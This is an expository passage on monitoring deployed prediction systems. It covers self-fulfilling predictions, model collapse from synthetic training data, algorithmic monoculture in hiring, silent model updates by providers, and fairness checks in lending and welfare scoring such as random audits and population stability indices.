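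Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size. If everyone paid the same interest, 20% of one group and 10% of the other would default, an average of 15%. The bank now sets interest by predicted risk. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 15% adds 0.2 points to a group's default rate, and each point below subtracts 0.2. The first model predicts 20% and 10%, and the actual rates become 21% and 9%. A model retrained on these results predicts 21% and 9%, and the rates become 21.2% and 8.8%. After a few more rounds, they settle at 21.25% and 8.75%.

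At that point, predictions match outcomes exactly and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. A monitor who compares predicted with actual defaults will find no fault, yet the bank's pricing created a fifth of the gap between the groups. The researchers proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the population. Without those conditions, retraining may never reach one. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a prediction can also make itself wrong. If a forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers onto other roads, the jam may never form.

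A stable model can even be useless. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that predictions can match outcomes in every subgroup and still explain none of the differences between people. For example, a job centre might predict that every jobseeker has a 50% chance of finding work, and its standard help for people with that score might give each of them exactly that chance. The forecast is correct for every group, but the centre cannot use it to decide whom to help, and a different forecast might have led to better results.

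In medicine, the same effect can hide serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited most.

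Suppose, for illustration, that when everyone is treated, 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 70 in the slow-growing group but falls to 20 in the fast-growing group. A common accuracy measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random survivor had a better score than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. A monitor would see the AUC rise from 0.60 to 0.75, even though 30 more patients die within six months.

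A model can also appear less accurate because it helps patients. If it directs an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, many of the predicted heart attacks will not occur, and its measured accuracy may fall. A hospital that withdrew the model for that reason would harm its patients. The mathematical results of van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple case with two kinds of patient and one treatment that the hospital previously gave to everyone or to no one, but they show that a monitor cannot judge from accuracy alone whether a model helps. The monitor also has to compare patients' survival with survival before the model was used, or with that of similar patients treated without it.

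### Models that train on the output of models

People publish the output of text and image generators online, and developers collect some of it to train later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term "model collapse" for the decline that can follow. Models first lose information about rare material in the original data. Later, their output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to that data.

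When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare expressions can disappear by chance alone. If an expression appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A model trained only on that sample may never produce the expression, and the next model would then have no example to learn from. Limits on what a model can represent and on how well it learns add other errors.

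Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when each version of a language model is trained on the previous version's output. They trained a small model, OPT-125m, further on a set of Wikipedia articles and used it to generate an artificial dataset of the same size. They then trained the next version on that dataset and repeated the process. Performance on the original articles fell, and later versions produced some text that the first would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

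Later work tested what happens when developers keep all the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or fell when they added the output to the earlier data.

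They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If data accumulate in equal batches, the newest batch makes up half of the data in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. Each round adds error in proportion to the square of that share, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit. For images, however, error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied by gender but seemed to lose finer details such as glasses.

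Researchers disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse and that each round of training may need fresh real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. However, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that when a bell-shaped distribution is repeatedly estimated from accumulated data, collapse is avoidable even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

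These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded. A model can meet that standard and still gain nothing from additional data. The share of fresh data also matters. In a test on artificial data, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image-style generators drifted when 10% of each round's data was fresh and stayed stable at 90%. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise describes a sufficient share of real data as critical for stability.

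All this evidence comes from proofs and laboratory experiments, not from commercial models in use. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites the argument that collapse, if it occurs, may reduce quality earlier and more severely for less-used languages and marginalised communities, because they are scarce in the data. Average scores could remain steady while this happened. A provider can prepare by keeping a dated archive of human-made data and testing each new version separately on rare languages and topics.

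### People who absorb a system's bias

Feedback loops can also run through people's judgement, as when providers train chatbots on user approval. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on loops of this kind with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

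The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The amplification came from noise in the labels. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random apart from the same bias, the network answered "more sad" every time, because always choosing the more common label gives the fewest errors if the images do not help to predict it.

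A new group of participants then gave their own answer to each set, saw the network's answer, and could change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before this phase and 61.4% by the last block of trials. These figures count only answers given before the network's answer appeared, so participants had learned the bias and were not just copying. There was no such increase in a matching experiment where participants saw other people's answers. When participants saw the network's answers but believed a person had given them, the figure rose to 55.3%, so both the answers and the AI label contributed.

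In a task about the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased one made their answers more biased. Participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence on them. In another experiment, people saw images of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Seeing these images increased bias in their choice of who looked most likely to hold that job.

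The experiments used short tasks with little at stake, and nobody retrained the network on the last group's answers, so they tested each step of the feedback loop but not the whole loop. They still raise a problem for the welfare office, because if caseworkers absorb the system's errors, their later judgements are no longer independent evidence about the system, even when they judge a file without seeing its score.

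### Signs of a loop that a monitor can measure

The most direct sign of a feedback loop is a growing gap between data the system influenced and data it did not. The welfare office, for example, could compare one district's share of the faults found through its scores with the district's share of those found in a random audit sample.

| Year | District's share of faults found through scores | District's share in random sample | Ratio |
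|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 38% | 29% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 47% | 28% | 1.7 |

A steady ratio above 1 suggests bias but not necessarily a feedback loop. A ratio that rises after each retraining, while the random sample barely changes, fits a loop much better. The provider can also train one version with the system's own findings and another without them, then compare their scores on the same applications. If the gap between their scores grows each year, the system's own findings are probably the cause.

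The comparison data must be independent of the system's decisions. Calls from residents are a better check on patrols than arrests are, but heavier policing may make people more or less willing to call. Other feedback loops need different measurements.

| Where the loop runs | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who turns up | Each group's share of applicants or users | A group shrinks after its refusals or errors increase |
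| The person | Debts, health or opinions after a decision | Similar people drift apart after different decisions |
| The record | Recorded details against a fresh measurement | The mismatch grows with each past decision |
| The outcome | Results for similar people with different predictions | The prediction itself appears to affect the result |
| Staff judgement | Answers given without seeing the score, against an outside standard | Staff increasingly make the system's errors |
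| Generated content | Variety and quality on rare topics | Rare material disappears while the average holds |

Testing whether a prediction affects the outcome is the hardest of these. People with high and low scores already differ, so a plain comparison cannot isolate the effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before a model goes into use and comparing the outcomes. With a standard significance test, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

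N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions. If a high-risk label raises defaults from 20% to 25%, N is about 536. If it raises them from 20% to 21%, N is about 12,500. At these sizes a typical result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time, and a careful study would need more people. The simple version also assumes that a prediction affects everyone alike, so harm to a small group could disappear in the average. And random labels are hard to defend when they decide who gets a loan or life-saving treatment.

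Predictions can also change the kinds of cases that arrive later. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for this effect in systems already in use. The test divides cases into ranges by one of their inputs, gives neighbouring ranges opposite predictions, and swaps the predictions at set intervals. If the mix of incoming cases shifts with the swaps, the predictions are probably the cause. An ordinary drift test would show only that something had changed. The method worked well on artificial data and on datasets with simulated feedback, with false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs where no feedback loop existed. However, it requires giving some people arbitrary predictions, and it detects a loop less reliably when fewer cases receive them.

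## How AI systems that depend on one another spread harm

A fault can pass from one system to another, or appear in many places at once because organisations rely on the same supplier. This happens through four kinds of dependence: many deployers use one model, one system takes another's output as its input, several offices read the same database, or a provider changes a model that other organisations' products run on. Each deployer may test its own system carefully and still miss the harm.

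### When many deployers use one model

Suppose the same good applicants apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' decisions are independent, the chance that all three reject a given person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three use the same model, the chance is 20%.

| Wrongful rejections per person | Independent decisions | Same model |
|---|---|---|
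| None | 512 people | 800 people |
| One | 384 people | 0 |
| Two | 96 people | 0 |
| Three | 8 people | 200 people |
| Total wrongful rejections | 600 | 600 |

Each employer's error rate is 20% in both columns, so an auditor who examines only one employer cannot tell the two situations apart. The right-hand column is an extreme case of outcome homogenisation, in which many systems fail the same people more often than would happen by chance. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

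*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real use. It uses pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Pymetrics screened applicants through online games and, for each job, trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players. It kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. It also used 42 of the models for more than one employer.

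Among people who applied to four jobs, 10% received no recommendation from the models. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have received none (0.418 to the power of four). Only 522 people applied to exactly ten jobs, and 4% of them, about 21 people, received no recommendation.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if the employers had decided independently. The comparison is loose, because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and rarely sent exactly the same application twice.

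The team also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when simulated applicants applied only to jobs linked by shared applicants to the ones they had really chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The data do not include how good the applicants were or who was finally hired, so they cannot show how many suitable people went without work.

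### Different suppliers, same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an audit that tested three competing commercial systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on each of 11 datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. The table compares how often all three systems failed on the same item with how often their individual error rates predict they would if their errors were independent.

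| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Opinion in reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Some of the excess may come from items that are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues left difficulty out of the calculation because what counts as difficult depends on who is judging. They easily labelled the faces that every system got wrong.

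Improvements in one provider's system did little for people whom every system had failed. Of the errors a system could have corrected from one year to the next, 27% were on items that both rivals had also got wrong, but these items made up only 10% of the errors it did correct. In one case, Amazon's system corrected its errors on 303 reviews, and none of them were reviews that both rivals had misread. A provider's falling error rate is therefore poor evidence that the worst-served people are better off.

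Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. However, more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and designs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three well-known models on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

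Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. Even when each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so model error may not account for the full 20%.

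The finding also affects monitoring, because many organisations use one language model to grade another's answers. In the same study, each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. A deployer that checks one model with another therefore still needs people to verify a sample of the answers.

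### Costs and benefits of a shared model

A shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a model in which two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking, then hires the highest-ranked person still available.

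Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire, under one of the standard ranking models the paper uses, is as follows.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
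| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both choose it, and each ends up with 1.236 instead of the 1.241 it could have had. Because the firms then share a ranking, the second repeats the first's oversights, whereas a separate evaluator could notice a good candidate the first had overlooked. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with a shared ranking, compared with 11.6% with separate evaluators.

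The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. And the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. These conditions do not always hold, and the benefit of a sufficiently accurate algorithm outweighs the loss. The loss can also be small. In two of the paper's examples, it was about 4% with two firms and about 0.2% with three. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose in their own interest, the total value of their hires is always at least half the best possible, provided each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This bound still allows a loss of up to half.

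Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend shared models against the charge that they exclude people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without work however many algorithms the firms use. A firm whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list, so a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. They also argue that bias may be easier to find and remove in a single model than in the combined effect of many. They concede that diverse models pool information better, and they are unsure whether firms could in practice combine many models into one.

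Kim and colleagues found further benefits when they simulated a whole job market. When firms shared one model, the applicants who found work got jobs higher on their own lists of preferences. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under the shared model, compared with about a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. People who could apply to only a few places were therefore at less of a disadvantage under a shared model. Employers did best with the newest models, which had correlated errors but were the most accurate.

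The argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to every service. A welfare office should pay everyone who qualifies, and a speech recogniser can work for any number of people. When every such system fails the same person, nobody else is served instead, so outcome homogenisation leaves more people with nothing.

### When one system's output feeds another

In humanitarian work, several AI tools may contribute to a single decision. *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* (2022) gives the example of a flood. An outside supplier's AI selects satellite images with little cloud. An analyst uses a second tool to map the water. Another team feeds the map into a third tool, which locates the worst-affected people and plans a route for the response team.

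Suppose each of the three tools is correct for 90% of villages, their errors are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The chain is then correct for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of villages. An agency that requires 90% accuracy of each tool would approve all three and still get wrong results for more than a quarter of the villages.

Corrections can make matters worse when they target the wrong tool. In the paper's scenario, the response team arrives at the wrong place and blames the flood map, although the route planner was at fault. The analyst updates the mapping tool with this false correction, which makes its maps less accurate. The route planner relies on those maps, so it sends the team to more wrong places. When the team next reports an error, it blames the route planner, but this time the map is wrong. Everyone has followed a sensible procedure for their own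 tool, yet the chain gets worse. The scenario is hypothetical, so it does not show how often this happens.

### When a shared database spreads a wrong flag

Suppose a welfare office wrongly flags a tenant for suspected fraud in a database that the city's tax and childcare offices also read. The tax office opens an inquiry because of the flag and records the inquiry in the same database. The childcare office's scoring system now counts two warnings, although both came from one mistake. The system delays the tenant's childcare payments, and the tenant misses shifts at work.

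Six months later, the tenant wins an appeal and the welfare office deletes its flag, but the tax office's entry and the childcare score remain. If an auditor then treats the tax inquiry as independent confirmation of the flag, the original mistake will count as a correct prediction.

Each entry needs a record of its source and of any earlier entry that prompted it, so that a correction can reach everything that followed from the mistake. The city could test this by taking 50 flags overturned on appeal and counting, 30 days later, how many offices still hold a copy of one or a score based on one.

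### When a provider changes a model without notice

Many organisations use a language model that runs on a provider's computers. Suppose the welfare office uses one to summarise applicants' letters before its own system scores them. The provider changes the model to write shorter summaries, which often leave out a recent illness or job loss. The office's system then scores more valid applications as suspicious. Checking the office's software logs or testing the letters for drift would not reveal the problem, because neither the office's software nor the letters have changed.

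*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose about changes to their models. All nine offer some form of version name, but only five document a name that stays fixed to one version, and only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. One of DeepSeek's names covered ten successive releases in 19 months. None of the providers gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one described in its safety evaluation. A single researcher did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores are based on public material, so they describe what the companies disclose and not their internal practice.

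The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service by default adds content filters that OpenAI's own service does not have. Only one of seven hosts disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the answers.

Outsiders can cheaply detect some changes to deployed language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment before it picks one, and some services reveal the highest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten providers. They compared the average probabilities in each run of 24 answers with those in the next 24, and flagged a shift only if it was both large in absolute terms and far outside the service's usual variation.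 They found 37 suspected changes. They also asked providers about earlier suspected changes. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply.

At the prices the researchers used, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $146 to $332 for older methods. But only 23% of the services they could reach through a large marketplace returned these probabilities. The method also cannot show what changed or whether the change harmed anyone, so a deployer that receives an alert still has to run a fixed set of its own cases and compare the results with earlier ones.

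### Dependency maps, version records and notice

A dependency map lists every model, database and outside service that can affect a decision, who runs each one, and where its output goes next. It also needs to include the cloud services and chip suppliers that the models depend on. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that models from different companies may share either one. A city that buys a second model as a backup gains little if one outage can stop both.

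The map should also show the path corrections take. *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* suggests giving one person or body responsibility for overseeing the network, even if it does not control every tool. It also recommends stress-testing the whole chain. In the flood example, an agency could insert a known error into the flood map, see where the response team ends up, and check whether the team's complaint reaches the analyst.

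For each decision, the log should contain the exact version, not just the product name, of every component, including the instructions and filters around a language model. Reliable version records are technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's study, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a user can later confirm that a version is identical to the one they tested.

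Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a provider must act on a change to its system. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation. A measurable shift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to components such as filters or system instructions would require disclosure within a set time. The thresholds have not been settled, and a provider could keep the system's answers to the known prompts stable while other answers change.

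Even where users can run such tests, contracts may discourage doing so. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for testing done in good faith in the public interest.

### Linking one person's results across deployers

None of these records shows whether the systems all fail the same people. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants, the share rejected by all three could be 0.8% if the errors are independent, or 20% if they fall on the same people. To find out, someone has to link each applicant's results across employers. Bommasani and colleagues could do this because pymetrics gave every applicant one identifier. The reports that large US employers file with the government contain only totals, so nobody can use them to link applicants.

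Pooling results across employers and jobs can hide another kind of harm. Across all pymetrics applications, no racial group's selection rate fell below 80% of the highest group's, the usual US threshold for closer scrutiny. But in 10.6% of the individual positions examined, the selection rate for Black applicants was significantly below that threshold.

Linking data creates a serious privacy risk. A file of everyone's rejections could reveal health problems, debts or repeated failure to find work. If employers could see it, it would act as a blacklist and spread wrong flags the way the city's shared database did. Removing names offers limited protection, because a person's sequence of applications may be enough to identify them.

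The agreement with pymetrics required the researchers to remove identifying details, encrypt the data, log who had access and delete everything when the agreement ended. Deletion protects applicants, but it prevents the researchers from following them for another five years. Long-term monitoring therefore needs an independent body that can keep each person's records linked while releasing only counts, such as how many people were rejected once, twice or three times.

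Such a body may not need data on everyone. In a random sample of 200 good applicants, all three employers would reject the same one or two people if they decided independently, but about 40 if they all used the same model. Detecting weaker overlap would require a sample of thousands, and volunteers might differ from other applicants. Where linking records is too intrusive, Bommasani and colleagues suggest using existing labour surveys to track how long job searches last. This protects privacy better, but a weak economy could also lengthen searches.

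### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest to include in a dependency map, because anyone can modify one and build it into a product without telling its developer. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it has no list of users to warn and cannot replace the copies they already run. This removes much of the advantage of being able to fix a fault in one place.

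A deployer that keeps its own copy of a model is protected from silent updates, since nobody else can change that copy. But many users rely on a hosted copy and don't have this protection. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, 34 affected open-weight models.

A code computed from a model's files can identify an exact copy, but the code changes if someone alters even one number in the model. Other methods compare a system's answers with those of known models to find the closest match, which can work after small modifications. But these methods require sending the system test questions, which an outsider usually cannot do with a model inside a welfare office. Buyers can ask suppliers to name the original model and every later modification, and a public register of these answers would let a developer or regulator warn the organisations listed. Abraham and Bucknall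 leave open-weight models to future work, because their disclosure rules depend on a provider that controls the running system.

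## Testing a running system for errors and unequal treatment

Records of data, versions and suppliers help explain a harm once someone suspects it. To detect the harm, a deployer has to keep measuring the system's errors and comparing them across groups. Banks already do part of this for credit scorecards, the models that estimate each applicant's chance of failing to repay, so lending is a useful example of how to get from logged data to an alert.

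### From the log to the alarm

A lender that uses a model to score loan applications should log, for each one, the inputs as the model received them, the model version, the score, the decision, any change that staff made to the decision, and the applicant's group where the law allows. Later it should add whether the borrower repaid. The log should also give the reason for each approval, so that an analyst can separate loans the model approved from loans a manager approved.

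Banks usually count a default when a customer misses three payments in a 12-month cycle, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). A lender therefore has to wait until next January to learn how this January's loans turned out. It also has to compare loans of the same age. Otherwise, a month of rapid lending would make the default rate appear to fall, because new borrowers have not yet had time to miss three payments.

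Comparing predicted with actual defaults also requires enough loans. If 100 customers have an average predicted risk of 5%, the lender expects five defaults, with a typical chance error of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about two, so seven defaults could easily be due to chance. Among 10,000 customers, 700 defaults instead of the expected 500 would be far more than chance would explain.

Some monitors update after every case. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents one that estimates the current gap between two groups' average credit scores without access to the bank's lending policy. The monitor worked well on simulated loans, but it assumes that repayment follows the decision immediately and that it can calculate how each repayment or default changes the average score. More generally, the overview *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) explains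 that without assumptions about how conditions change, a monitor can assess the fairness of a finite series of outcomes but not of an endless one. A lender therefore needs such assumptions to make any claim about the fairness of its future decisions.

The lender then chooses which groups to compare and how large a gap triggers action. Regulators often leave these choices to the deployer. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. According to the consultancy KPMG, the new guidance contains no enforceable standards, though supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

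The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) assesses its own model for scoring requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. In its *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), it weighed statistical gaps against the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the effect on claimants. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reported that an assessment in February 2024 had found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic analysed. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, regards such results as proof of bias in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. The model was still in use in April 2026, according to Trendall (2026) in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, and in August the IMA, a UK watchdog for citizens' rights, closed its inquiry into possible nationality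 discrimination without further action.

Statistical significance is a poor threshold at this scale. The model scores about a million people a year, and with two groups of 500,000, even a gap between 10.0% and 10.2% would be significant. A useful threshold is the smallest gap that matters.

It can also be far too loose. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming a benefit for time off with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports obtained the agency's later procedure for checking fairness and describes it in *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. The procedure compares each group's share of the model's selections with its share of a random sample, and a group fails only if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. If women made up half of the random sample, they could make up almost 75% of the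 people selected, nearly three times as many as men, and the agency would not examine the disparity further.

### Random audit samples

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. The direct solution is to approve a small random share of applicants regardless of their score or, in a welfare office, to investigate a random share of cases. Error rates in that sample can then be used to estimate the rates for all applicants or cases.

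*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a rare sample of this kind, 1,967 small loans in Spain that the online lender Monedo had approved at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way. Anyone who judged applicants by Monedo's ordinary customers would have greatly underestimated the risk.

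About 1,300 of the 1,967 loans in the sample went bad. At the normal rate, about 770 would have, so the sample produced roughly 530 extra bad loans, each of which also left a borrower in arrears.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes that lenders limit the cost of exploratory loans by controlling how often they make them and how far below the usual cut-off they go. It also finds that lenders who never explore can end up with cut-offs that are too high, which shuts out minority applicants. Lenders who go only a little below the cut-off still learn nothing about people with much lower scores. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, choosing 8% of actions at random lowered the expected result by only about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision, but the test did not measure the effect on the cash finally collected.

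Another option is to estimate the missing outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues assigned each refused applicant a probability of default from an existing score, used those probabilities to simulate outcomes many times, and evaluated the model on accepted and refused applicants together. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. They could verify the improvement only because they had the random sample.

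In welfare, random checks burden claimants. When Swedish caseworkers checked a random sample of applications for the sick-child benefit, about 80% contained no wrongly paid day, so most of the people checked had done nothing wrong. An office can reduce this burden by continuing payments during a random check. Random checks also provide a baseline that no amount of data on selected cases can supply. Lighthouse Reports analysed investigation data on 1,047 people selected at random and 5,082 selected by the model. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women.

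*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found a similar mismatch in United States tax audits. Random audits showed that the share of taxpayers who understate their tax rises with income, but ordinary audits spike among the lowest earners. A random sample can also provide a baseline for measuring a model's performance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection.

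As with a test set, an office can sample small groups more heavily and weight the results to match the population. But no sampling scheme corrects a bad label. The Swedish agency estimated fraud by counting every application with two or more wrongly paid days as intentional fraud, although nobody had investigated intent. That rule classified nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes as fraud, whereas a cut-off of four days would have classified just over 6% that way.

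### Drift in the inputs

Because outcomes take a year, banks also watch for earlier signs of trouble in the inputs and scores. The standard measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into bands, for example by income or score, and compares each band's present share, p, with its share when the bank built the model, q:

PSI = sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p / q).

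If applicants were once split evenly between two bands and are now split 60/40, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.1 × ln(1.2) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 indicates a large change. The split would have to reach about 66/34 for the PSI to exceed 0.1, and about 74/26 for it to exceed 0.25.

These thresholds don't account for the number of applicants. With ten bands and only 100 applicants, chance alone produces an average PSI close to 0.1. Ordinary significance tests do account for it, but in very large samples they flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the size of the change, for example by how much the old and new distributions overlap.

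Drift can occur without harm. For example, an advertising campaign may bring in more young applicants, but the model may predict as well for them as for everyone else. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated loan portfolios whose mix changed in cycles while the link between scores and outcomes stayed fixed. At the usual thresholds, the population stability index (PSI) triggered an alarm in every run.

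Harm can also occur without drift. If interest rises, borrowers may struggle to pay even though the model's inputs look the same. A model that has treated one group badly from the start will also have a PSI near zero, because nothing has changed. An overall figure can also hide a large change in a small group. Suppose 20% of applicants in every group used to fall in the high-risk band, and the share rises to 50% in one group that makes up a tenth of applicants. The overall share rises only to 23%, for a PSI of about 0.005. The PSI for that group alone is 0.42.

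The index cannot show what kind of change has occurred, so an analyst has to find out whether the people changed or only their records did. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks the credit record of everyone in the market. This adds an enquiry to each person's file, and a scorecard that treats enquiries as a warning sign then rates everyone as riskier, although their finances are the same.

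### False alarms from repeated tests

A conventional test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A lender that runs an independent test on each month's data has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. If it instead retests all the data gathered so far each month, the chance is lower because the tests share data, but it is still roughly 20%.

The same happens with confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Xu simulated 36 monthly checks of a model that never changed. All 36 intervals contained the true value in only 14% to 18% of runs.

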